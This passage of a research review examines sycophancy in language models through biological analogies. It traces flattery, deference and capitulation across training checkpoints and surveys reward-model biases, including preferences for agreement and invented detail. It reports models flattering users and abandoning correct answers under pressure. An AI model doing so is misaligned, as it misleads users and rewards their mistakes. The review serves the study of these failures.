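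A bigger difference is that a model has no population. One can treat its possible answers as the population, as Soubki and colleagues do with pairs of prompts and answers, but these "individuals" all depend on the same parameters. A female widowbird that chooses a long-tailed male doesn't change the other males' tails, but an update that makes one warm reply more likely may also make the model warmer in replies to questions that no judge has scored. A trait could therefore spread much faster than among animals, and appear in replies where nothing selected for it.

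The variation can also come from outside the model. In DPO, developers can use pairs of answers that other models wrote, including answers their own model would almost never give. Such answers are more like migrants from another population than mutations. The claim that training only drew out tendencies the model already had is weaker when it trains on these answers than when it trains on its own.

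Answers don't reproduce. Training makes its lasting changes in the model's parameters. For traits visible in the text, this makes the mathematics simpler than in biology, where offspring may differ from their parents, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it. But the lack of offspring rules out two of biologists' four explanations for mate preferences, at least within one training run. A rater can't gain offspring that inherit an answer's good genes, or sons that inherit its attractiveness. Raters may still choose an answer because it is useful to them (direct benefits) or because it appeals to a taste they already had (sensory bias). The main alternative to a sensory-bias explanation of flattery is therefore that people get something from it, such as encouragement to keep writing.

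Judges also differ from female animals in that developers often freeze the reward model during a run, while the receivers in nature can evolve. John and colleagues argue that selection on the regulator limits how far a proxy diverges from its goal. For example, a peahen whose taste leads her to poor mates leaves fewer descendants with the same taste. Mistakes don't change a frozen reward model, so this limit is missing until someone intervenes. The animal cases are therefore a poor guide to how exaggerated a model's traits will become, and they may well understate it.

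Developers, however, can test the judge's preferences before training begins, retrain it, or correct its scores. Shapira and colleagues, for example, derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising. A frog has no such control over its mate's hearing. In this respect feedback training is more like breeding dogs or pigeons, where the breeder chooses what to select for and can change their mind. Breeders have tastes too, so having this choice doesn't remove the bias, but developers don't have to leave it in place.

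### Pope's objection to evolutionary analogies

A more general objection is that evolution is the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. Pope (2023) makes this case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, arguing against the "sharp left turn", the forecast that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human capabilities did after a long period of slow biological change.

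Pope attributes the human leap to the removal of a bottleneck peculiar to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learned is lost when it dies. At a conservative two updates a second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. When culture let people pass on even a small part of what they had learned, progress became vastly faster. AI training has no such bottleneck to remove, because developers don't train a model through billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small change to the design of the next.

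Pope draws a strict rule from this. If we understand the mechanism behind something that happened in evolution, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI, then evolution isn't useful even as an illustration. Pope gives the example of a car company whose cars explode because it fitted landmines as hubcaps, so other car makers have nothing to learn from its crash data.

The rule is a good one and counts against some of the analogies here. Fisher's runaway fails it for a single run with a frozen judge, because the judge's preference can't grow with the trait. Sensory bias does better because its mechanism is simpler. Something with existing preferences selects among variants, and the preferred variants become more common. The mathematics of selection requires only a set of variants and a change in how common each one is, not genes, mating or death. Soubki and colleagues define the weight of an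 answer as its probability after an update divided by its probability before. They use these weights and a score for the trait to recover the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population's average trait.

This reply is limited because the mathematics applies to any reweighting, including many that have nothing to do with evolution. Its fit with feedback training is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the biology carries over. Someone who accepts Pope's rule could use the mathematics without the animal research and lose very little when calculating how much a trait will increase. The animal research is more useful for working out why a judge has a preference, because biologists have spent decades trying to distinguish preferences that existed before a signal from those that evolved with it.

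## Do flattery and deference exist in a model before it is trained on preferences?

A few developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage of training. Anyone can give the same prompts to the base model, the SFT model and the preference-trained model to see at which stage a behaviour appears. Unlike biologists, researchers who study these models can therefore test the ancestor itself.

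If the model is the receiver, its habit of going along with users counts as a sensory bias only if it existed before preference training. The model needs to flatter only occasionally before that training if the judge is the receiver, because training can then select from this standing variation.

### An early disagreement about base models

Ethan Perez and colleagues published an early measurement of how often models side with the user in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Each test item opens with a short biography of the user. In one, Mark, a researcher from Seattle, says that work on interpreting AI models is valuable, then asks whether the model agrees that most of it is on the wrong track. A model that always sides with the user scores 100%, and one that ignores the biography should score about 50%. According to Yao and colleagues, the study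 found that large pretrained models already tended to side with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. That same year, however, Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models. It increased with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further.

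These results don't strictly contradict each other, since the three companies' models had different pretraining data. The test also may not measure flattery in a base model, which hasn't been trained to answer as an assistant. Given Mark's introduction, his question and the word "Answer:", the model may be predicting what Mark himself would reply, in which case agreeing with his views would be a sensible guess.

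### Three models followed from base to release

Yang and colleagues tested every published checkpoint of three open models on the same kind of opinion questions and on two other benchmarks, SycEval and ELEPHANT. SycEval measures how often a rebuttal makes a model abandon a correct answer, and ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy. Scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final release |
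|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
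| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

All three base models side with the user on 71–72% of the opinion questions, which is closer to Perez and colleagues' result than to nostalgebraist's. SFT raises the scores on opinions and social sycophancy in every model, by between 8 and 35 points. Preference training changes the scores much less. It raises them in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine is an increase of only about 0.3 points. This is why Yang and colleagues find that SFT checkpoints already reach at least 92% of the preference-trained score.

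The 92% figure is a ratio of raw scores, which makes preference training look a little less important than it was. A neutral model scores 50% on the opinion questions, so the ratio gives SFT credit for agreement that would happen by chance, and for whatever the base model already did. Tülu 3 went from 72.1% in the base model to 92.0% after preference training. SFT added 12.7 of those 19.9 points, or 64%, and preference training added the other 7.2, mostly on philosophical questions, which SFT had barely affected. SmolLM3 was already at 91.8% before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

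SycEval pools two kinds of question, and their results went in opposite directions. On school mathematics, the rate at which models gave up correct answers fell by 27 to 30 points between the base model and SFT. On medical questions it rose in all three models, by 2.6 points in OLMo 3 and by more than 18 in the other two. Base models score highest overall, which seems to suggest that post-training (everything after pretraining) makes models less sycophantic. But the mathematics result may have more to do with competence than with sycophancy, because a model that has learned to work through a sum has a better reason to stick to its answer.

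SycEval also mixes two behaviours that turn out to develop differently. Each rebuttal names a wrong answer and comes in four strengths, from plain disagreement to an invented journal article. Half of the rebuttals follow the model's answer, to test capitulation, and the rest come before the question, to test deference.

Flattery is easier to see in a part of ELEPHANT that uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Yang and colleagues took 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted how often replies still offered emotional validation. Human commenters did so 7% of the time. Among coherent replies, the base models did so 14–20% of the time and the SFT models 59–74%. The base models' figures are uncertain because only 15–45% of their replies were coherent enough to count. So base models flatter occasionally, and SFT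 makes flattery the usual response.

These posts also show that a small average can hide large changes. After preference training, validation rose by 13.6 points in OLMo 3 but fell by 9.9 in SmolLM3 and 7.8 in Tülu 3. OLMo 3 is the only one of the three whose scores rose on all three benchmarks at this stage, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* found that agreement more than doubled in the same model. Preference training seems able to increase or reduce flattery substantially, depending on the data, but Yang and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that flattery usually starts with preference training.

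### What the training data contain

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The team recorded these when a model answered an opinion question with the user's view and when it answered with the opposite view, and called the average difference between the two a "sycophancy direction". Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations raised sycophancy by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 points in Tülu 3, on a 100-point scale. It changed OLMo 3's score by only 0.8 points, although subtracting the direction made that model less sycophantic.

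Yang and colleagues then measured how far each training example pointed in this direction. On average, SFT and preference data scored the same in SmolLM3, SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But SFT used about 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. They conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

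This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. The highest-scoring dataset for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consists of mathematics problems about invented people. In a typical example, which contains no flattery, the model works out what a Mr. Johnson will spend on entry fees and snacks when he takes three children to the swimming pool. The direction may be detecting named people and a cheerful tone, which Yang and colleagues noticed in the high-scoring examples.

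DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the average level of sycophancy in preference data is also the wrong thing to compare. A dataset full of flattery would teach none if both answers in each pair flattered equally. Yang and colleagues measured the difference in sycophancy, and the preferred answers scored higher in all three models. Training should therefore have made all three more sycophantic, but five of the nine benchmark scores fell or stayed the same. Either the direction poorly predicts what a dataset teaches, or other features of the preferred answers outweighed that difference.

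### Push and firmness

A claim in the prompt changes a model's answer only if its influence is stronger than the model's attachment to that answer. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the two separately. Firmness is how far the model's own answer leads the alternative before anyone suggests it, and push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. If $a$ is the model's own answer and $b$ is the one the user names, then

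$$\text{push} \;=\; \underbrace{\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}}_{\text{firmness}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log\frac{p(a\mid \text{claim})}{p(b\mid \text{claim})}}_{\text{lead that remains}}$$

The model can switch to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Both are measured in logits, and a lead of one logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

Suppose a base model's logit for Canberra is 1.5 higher than its logit for Sydney, so Canberra has 82% of the probability the two share. The user writes, "I think the answer is Sydney", which shifts the gap by 2 logits toward Sydney. Canberra now trails by 0.5 logits, with 38%, and the model's answer flips. After post-training, Canberra leads by 6 logits, or 99.8%. The same sentence now shifts the gap by 4 logits, but Canberra still leads by 2, with 88%, and the answer stays the same. The user's remark moved the post-trained model twice as far in logits,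 though counting only flips would suggest that post-training had made the model resistant to users.

Real models behave somewhat like this. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each running from a base model to a released one, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the models 2 to 20 times firmer, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by only a few points. When the claim came before the question, the released models flipped less often than their base models, even though the claim pushed them no less.

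De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. On identical questions, base models gave up the right answer under pressure 23.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for their post-trained versions. The improvement came from firmness, which rose by a median of 10.75 logits. Post-training made models more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

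A larger push doesn't by itself mean a more suggestible model. If training tripled every logit, firmness and push would both triple, but no answer would change. In raw logits, pressure moved the post-trained models further than the base models. When De Marez and colleagues divided each shift by the typical spread of the model's own leads, the difference was no longer detectable. It seems safest to say that post-training makes models firmer and leaves their suggestibility to claims in the prompt about the same.

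### Deference in base models

If deference comes from pretraining, a base model should already respond more to some sources than to others. Yao and colleagues varied who claimed that the answer was B and how. The claim came from a professor who specialises in the topic, a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", or the user, who guessed it, said it or insisted on it. The researchers ranked these versions by how much each moved the model and picked out ten comparisons, such as whether the professor moved it more than the unreliable stranger. They made each comparison in five pairs of base and released models on four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the direction was the same before and after post-training.

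The figure measures the order of the sentences, not the size of their effects, and most of the ten comparisons are large ones. Post-training also reordered sentences in the middle of the ranking. Still, the result is hard to explain if base models have no deference, because there would then be no order to preserve.

Some of what looks like deference is a response to an option merely being mentioned. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as this bare mention, while the professor's or the user's opinion had an effect about one logit larger. That difference is the part that depends on who is speaking. It grew to between two and four logits in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, though some of the growth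 may reflect their larger logits in general. It stayed about the same in the Llama 3.1 lineage, which includes Tülu 3.

Base models also gave more weight to a user who insisted than to a professor who simply stated the answer. But when Yao and colleagues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" for OLMo-2's base model, it gave more weight to the professor. A base model's deference to users in particular may therefore depend on how the prompt is formatted.

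### A result that points the other way

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave five base models and their released versions questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact and a set of worked examples with wrong answers. Llama 3.1's base model switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, and its released version about 5,950 times. Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo-2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Only Qwen2.5's base model switched often, and it did so more often than its released version.

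Yao and colleagues tested four of these five base models. In their tests, the base models flipped more often than the released ones when the claim came before the question. So their suggested explanation for how the two studies fit together, that Gupta's team counted flips and theirs measured push, doesn't work.

Differences in prompts and in base-model accuracy might each explain some of the conflict, but neither can explain all of it. Gupta and colleagues gave base models exactly the same prompts as the released models, including chat formatting, which is unfamiliar to a model that has only learned to continue documents. However, Yao and colleagues ran their base models with and without chat formatting and found little difference. The base models may also have answered fewer questions correctly to begin with, which left them fewer right answers to lose. But for OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues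 report a rate among questions the model could answer, and it still rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

The conflict remains unexplained. De Marez and colleagues prompted base models in the models' own plain format, and the models deferred on nearly a quarter of questions. Two of the three studies therefore find substantial deference before post-training.

Gupta and colleagues also found signs of deference inside the base models. They trained a simple classifier on a base model's activations to predict which questions the released version would give in on. The classifier scored 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 when it didn't, where 0.5 is chance. For five other cues, the average scores were 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. So a user's opinion affects these base models' activations in a way that predicts later behaviour, and does so more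 clearly than the other cues, even though it rarely changes the base models' answers. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the opinion may produce a push that is too small to cause a flip.

### The capacity to play a sycophant

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for sycophancy much earlier, in checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 3. They prompted each checkpoint to continue stories about a character with a trait such as sycophancy or malice, and stories about a character with the opposite trait. The difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of story gave a direction for the trait, much like the one Yang and colleagues used. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though the timing varied between traits.

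Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding these early directions to the finished assistant made it express the trait more strongly, so post-training had not replaced them. The directions did change during pretraining, and the earliest were only modestly similar to the final ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would be identical).

The result establishes that the capacity for flattery exists long before any judge rewards it, which is what standing variation requires. It does not show that the model flatters anyone that early, because a model can learn to write flatterers from internet text without being one. The result also counts against the simple account that preference training increases the trait, since in OLMo 3 the same directions produced *less* sycophancy after DPO than after SFT. This seems to conflict with the increases that Yang and colleagues measured in the same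 model at the same stage. But the two measures are different, and DPO could make a model flatter more by default while also making it harder to push further toward flattery.

### Capitulation appears with post-training

In Yao and colleagues' test of capitulation, the simplest objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which includes no argument and suggests no other answer. They could test three base models this way, but not OLMo-2's, which stopped answering with a letter. The three mostly kept their answers. Except for Qwen2.5 on the questions where it was least firm, they gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at any level of firmness, and almost none of the answers that were firmest.

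Every post-trained checkpoint gave in to objections more often than its base model. When correct answers were loosely held, released models abandoned more than half of them, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all. Even among the most firmly held fifth, they abandoned between 6% and 52%. An objection without a reason is weak evidence at best, so a nearly certain model should hardly ever change its answer.

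Base models may stick to their answers partly because an answer that appears once in a document tends to appear again, which would lead the model to repeat the answer already in its context. Even if so, the post-trained models respond to objections in a way that their base models do not.

Base models gave in more often when the objection named an alternative. If the user replied, "I think the answer is B", Llama 3.1's base model switched on about half of its questions, however certain it had been. Mistral's base model switched only when it had slightly favored its first answer. The post-trained models switched on 61–100% of questions overall, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the only post-trained model that clearly switched less when it was more certain, and on the questions it was most certain about, it switched less than its base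 model did. So the claim that models don't capitulate before post-training holds when the user simply objects, but only partly when the user suggests another answer.

Yao and colleagues mention one result that would contradict even this. They cite *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) as finding that small base models give in to a bare challenge about half the time. The paper does report rates of 40.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 51.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, but "base" there seems to mean the model before the researchers altered its activations. The replies contain lines such as "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", which is how a chat assistant writes. The paper doesn't name the exact checkpoints, but these were very probably post-trained models, in which case the rates fit the rest of the evidence.

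Genadi and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, concentrated on the user's objection and the model's own apology. When they adjusted these heads, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 51.7% to 25.0%, and Gemma's from 40.7% to 34.4%. A model that gives in therefore does seem to be responding to a particular cue, as a receiver would, though post-training probably supplied most of the response in this case.

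### What came before what

Deference comes closest to meeting the requirement that the bias existed before preference training. Most of the evidence shows it in base models, where it could come from a habit of following the context rather than a tendency to please. Giving a professor's claims more weight than a stranger's would also help a model predict text. The strong effect of merely mentioning an option fits this explanation. On this account, the user's opinion works as a sensory trap. The main reason for doubt is the low flip rates that Gupta and colleagues reported.

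Capitulation to a bare objection does not qualify as a tendency the model already had after pretraining. It did exist before preference training in both the Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 lineages, because it was present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any judge had compared two of the model's answers. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint gave in more than any later checkpoint in its lineage, and DPO reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, capitulation appeared at SFT, then grew through DPO and the final stage.

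SFT comes between pretraining and preference training, so a behaviour that appears there doesn't fit neatly into the biological scheme. The example answers can bring in a trait from outside, as migrants can bring one into a population. No judge scores the model's own answers at this stage, so a judge's taste can't have drawn the trait out of the model directly, but it may have shaped the examples. Yang and colleagues point out that larger commercial models wrote a sizeable share of the SFT data for the models in their tests. Those larger models had been through preference training themselves, so some of the flattery that appears at SFT could reflect earlier raters' tastes, passed on through another model's writing. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the companies don't publish their training recipes.

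Even a base model may have some of this influence. Gupta and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Among the base models, only Qwen2.5's followed misleading cues as readily as an assistant, and it also gave in most to a bare objection when it was unsure. That may be a coincidence, and Gupta and colleagues could not test this. If it isn't, then a base model trained on assistants' writing doesn't show what pretraining alone produces, and studying that would require a model trained only on text from before chatbots were common.

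Flattery falls between deference and capitulation. Base models sometimes offer undeserved comfort, and supervised fine-tuning makes it the usual reply. By the time a judge starts comparing answers, the model already produces many flattering answers and some frank ones, which is enough variation for preference training to select from.

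## What do human raters and reward models favour besides quality?

Preference training makes flattery more or less common depending on which answers the judge scores higher. Developers want the judge to reward good answers, but people and reward models both learn what a good answer looks like from limited experience, and that experience doesn't determine how they will respond to many of the answers a model can produce.

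### Why recognisers have preferences their task didn't require

A rat trained to choose a 4:3 rectangle over a square will then choose a longer 3:2 rectangle over the 4:3 one. In *Processing bias*, a review of how perception shapes preference, Renoult and Mendelson (2019) call this "peak shift" and explain that the 3:2 shape is a clearer example of what separates rectangles from squares. Any rule that scores the 4:3 rectangle above the square would satisfy the training, and the simplest such rules score longer rectangles higher still.

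Chickens do something similar with human faces. After learning to pick out the average female face from a range of male and female faces, they responded most strongly to a more feminine one, which people also rated the most beautiful. Some biologists think men find such faces attractive because they indicate fertility, but that can hardly explain the chickens' response.

In 1993 the biologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak evolved simple artificial neural networks to recognise males of their own species. The networks developed hidden preferences, responding more strongly to some patterns that no male had yet displayed than to the males' actual patterns. When the males could evolve too, their patterns became exaggerated. Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that the networks were far too simple to represent an animal's brain, and that their odd preferences might come from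 that simplicity.

Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan then evolved networks to recognise the túngara frog's call. The networks' responses to unfamiliar calls predicted those of female frogs. In later work, networks that had first learned a series of calls resembling those of the frog's ancestors predicted the females' responses best. So a recogniser's biases can depend on what it learned earlier as well as on its current task.

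We can't work out a judge's biases from its task alone, so we have to measure them. Human readers have some biases that are unrelated to content. Renoult and Mendelson report that people trust a text more, and follow its instructions more willingly, when the type contrasts strongly with the background.

### What raters rewarded

Research on whether judges favour sycophancy largely starts from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowd-workers for the AI company Anthropic had chosen the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether they matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then estimated how much each feature counted:

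$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if $B$ does, and $0$ if they don't differ, while $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

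Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of the raters' choices, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 0.24 points of reward. This bias is small, and its effect on a model's behaviour depends on how training amplifies it. The finding is also a correlation, so raters may have preferred agreeable answers for other qualities that the 23 features missed.

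Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference more directly, using prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the agreeing answer, which was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the bare correction gave no reasons. Against a correction that explained the mistake, the agreeing answer usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true.

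Crowd-workers also compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answers didn't flatter them, and their mistakes suggest that they couldn't always tell a good argument from a bad one. A preference for being told one is right is a different bias, and measuring it requires people to judge answers to their own questions. In hh-rlhf the crowd-workers had written the prompts, so both biases could have affected their choices.

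### Validation, vagueness and the user's framing

Most questions that people bring to a chatbot for advice have no correct answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared 11 models' answers to 3,027 requests for advice with human replies in *ELEPHANT*, which introduced a benchmark of social sycophancy. They also checked whether the preferred answers in four preference datasets were more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

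| | Human replies | Average of 11 models | Preferred / rejected answers, three datasets with advice queries | Preferred / rejected answers, hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 22% | 72% | 38% / 33% | 5% / 4% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 21% | 84% | 58% / 54% | 47% / 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 60% | 88% | 18% / 19% | 55% / 55% |

The prompts differ between columns, so the useful comparison is between the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. Preferred answers were significantly more validating and less direct, but only by one to six points, while the models exceeded the human baseline by 50 and 63 points. If the judges' preferences caused most of that excess, training must have amplified them a great deal. Otherwise, most of the excess had another source, possibly SFT, during which validation rose substantially.

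The models accepted the user's framing 28 points more often than people did, yet raters showed no preference for answers that did so. These raters' preferences therefore can't explain the habit. A base model's tendency to follow its context might explain it, and SFT may have strengthened that tendency.

### How much flattery users want

People rate replies more highly when the replies take their side in a problem of their own. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model that either took their side or didn't. Across the three experiments, participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the supportive model more and were more inclined to use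 it again. Making the replies sound warmer and more human had little effect on these ratings, so it seems that people liked being told they were right.

Participants who received the sycophantic model's responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They often described the model as "objective" or "fair". Raters who favour sycophantic responses may therefore sincerely believe they are rewarding impartiality, which is a problem for anyone who relies on their ratings.

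People liked having their views confirmed long before chatbots existed, and the same paper cites earlier psychological research on this preference. So the human bias meets the requirement that it existed before the signal, and does so more clearly than the túngara frog's preference for chucks.

These experiments compared support with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so they can't separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, two told to be agreeable to different degrees, and a default version with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%.

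In one study 200 people discussed policy questions with one of these versions, and in another 198 people used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but neither agreeable version got significantly better ratings than the default. With only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest advantage. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) did find that participants' ratings of the warmth of replies generally peaked at the middle of five levels, which ran from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Replies at the middle level were supportive but still balanced, and in most conditions ratings fell at the levels above it.

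People seem to want some support, but not as much as possible. The rat, by contrast, responded more strongly to a more extreme rectangle. A preference for moderate support fits the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw an unusually flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. It may also matter that Naveed and Fain's default version already sided with users on 71.7% of questions in a survey about language research. Training may have brought ordinary assistants close to the level of support people like best, or people may have got used to how these assistants behave.

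### Which biases reward models have

Reward models learn from judgments like these, but they also develop biases of their own. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. For each model, they took questions on which it scored the correct option highest, added a suggestion from the user, and recorded how often the model then favoured the suggested option.

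| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column of figures and 100% in the second. All five models score well above 0% in the first. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, yet one follows wrong suggestions almost twice as often as the other, so preference data and training method matter a lot. The two 8B Skywork models have different base models but the same training recipe, and they differ by only seven points.

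Agreement is hard to separate from quality, because a user's suggestion is often right. Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' biases about length and expressions of doubt by removing simple directions from the models' activations. Doing the same for agreement reduced helpful agreement along with the harmful kind, or had other drawbacks. Like a female fish that prefers redder males, the reward model relies on a cue that is useful only on average, so it can go wrong.

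The direction of length bias varied between reward models. The older DeBERTa model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised long answers so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated outright than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the same phrase to *correct* answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

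Fein and colleagues knew in advance which biases to look for. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for unknown ones in Skywork-V2-8B, which is the Skywork-Llama-8B of the table and led a prominent ranking of reward models at the time. A language model read sampled answers with their scores and proposed features that high-scoring answers seemed to share. Another rewrote answers to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. For a feature $A$, the strength of the bias is the average difference in reward:

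$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\,\big]$$

A feature counted as a bias if $R(A)$ was positive but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it. Each round of the search kept the most promising features and generated variations on them. The search produced 17 candidates, 10 of which passed a final test on new prompts.

The strangest preference was for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search started from the mistaken idea that the reward model favoured spelling mistakes, and reached triple spacing after three rounds of variation. Triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41 points, even though Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Few raters would probably reward this, so it looks like one of Enquist and Arak's hidden preferences, a response that the training examples did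 not determine.

Another bias, toward invented detail, is easier to trace to people. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, adding specific invented details raised the reward by about 2.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters should then choose the invented version about 93% of the time. Claude chose it 16% of the time. Raters who can't check the facts may well prefer a detailed answer, and the reward model could have learned this from them. Because the search used Claude as its judge, it could not identify biases that Claude shared with the reward model.

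### Preferences inherited from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that produces a score. The reward model keeps what the language model learned from text. To see whether this affects the scores, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied 10 leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

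The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships. The underlying language models differed in the same way before anyone trained them as reward models. Christian and colleagues also used the algebra behind DPO to compare the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models. In all 21 pairings, the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

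They then trained their own reward models from both families, using the same data and settings. The gap was widest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training but did not close. Bringing the two families close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that wasn't enough for models built on Qwen, a third family.

Learning to predict text gives a reward model preferences before it has seen any judgments, and those preferences then affect which answers earn a reward. This is the closest parallel in AI training to a sense organ shaped for another purpose, as the water mite's was for catching prey. Human raters are a looser parallel, since their liking for agreement may always have been about dealing with other people.

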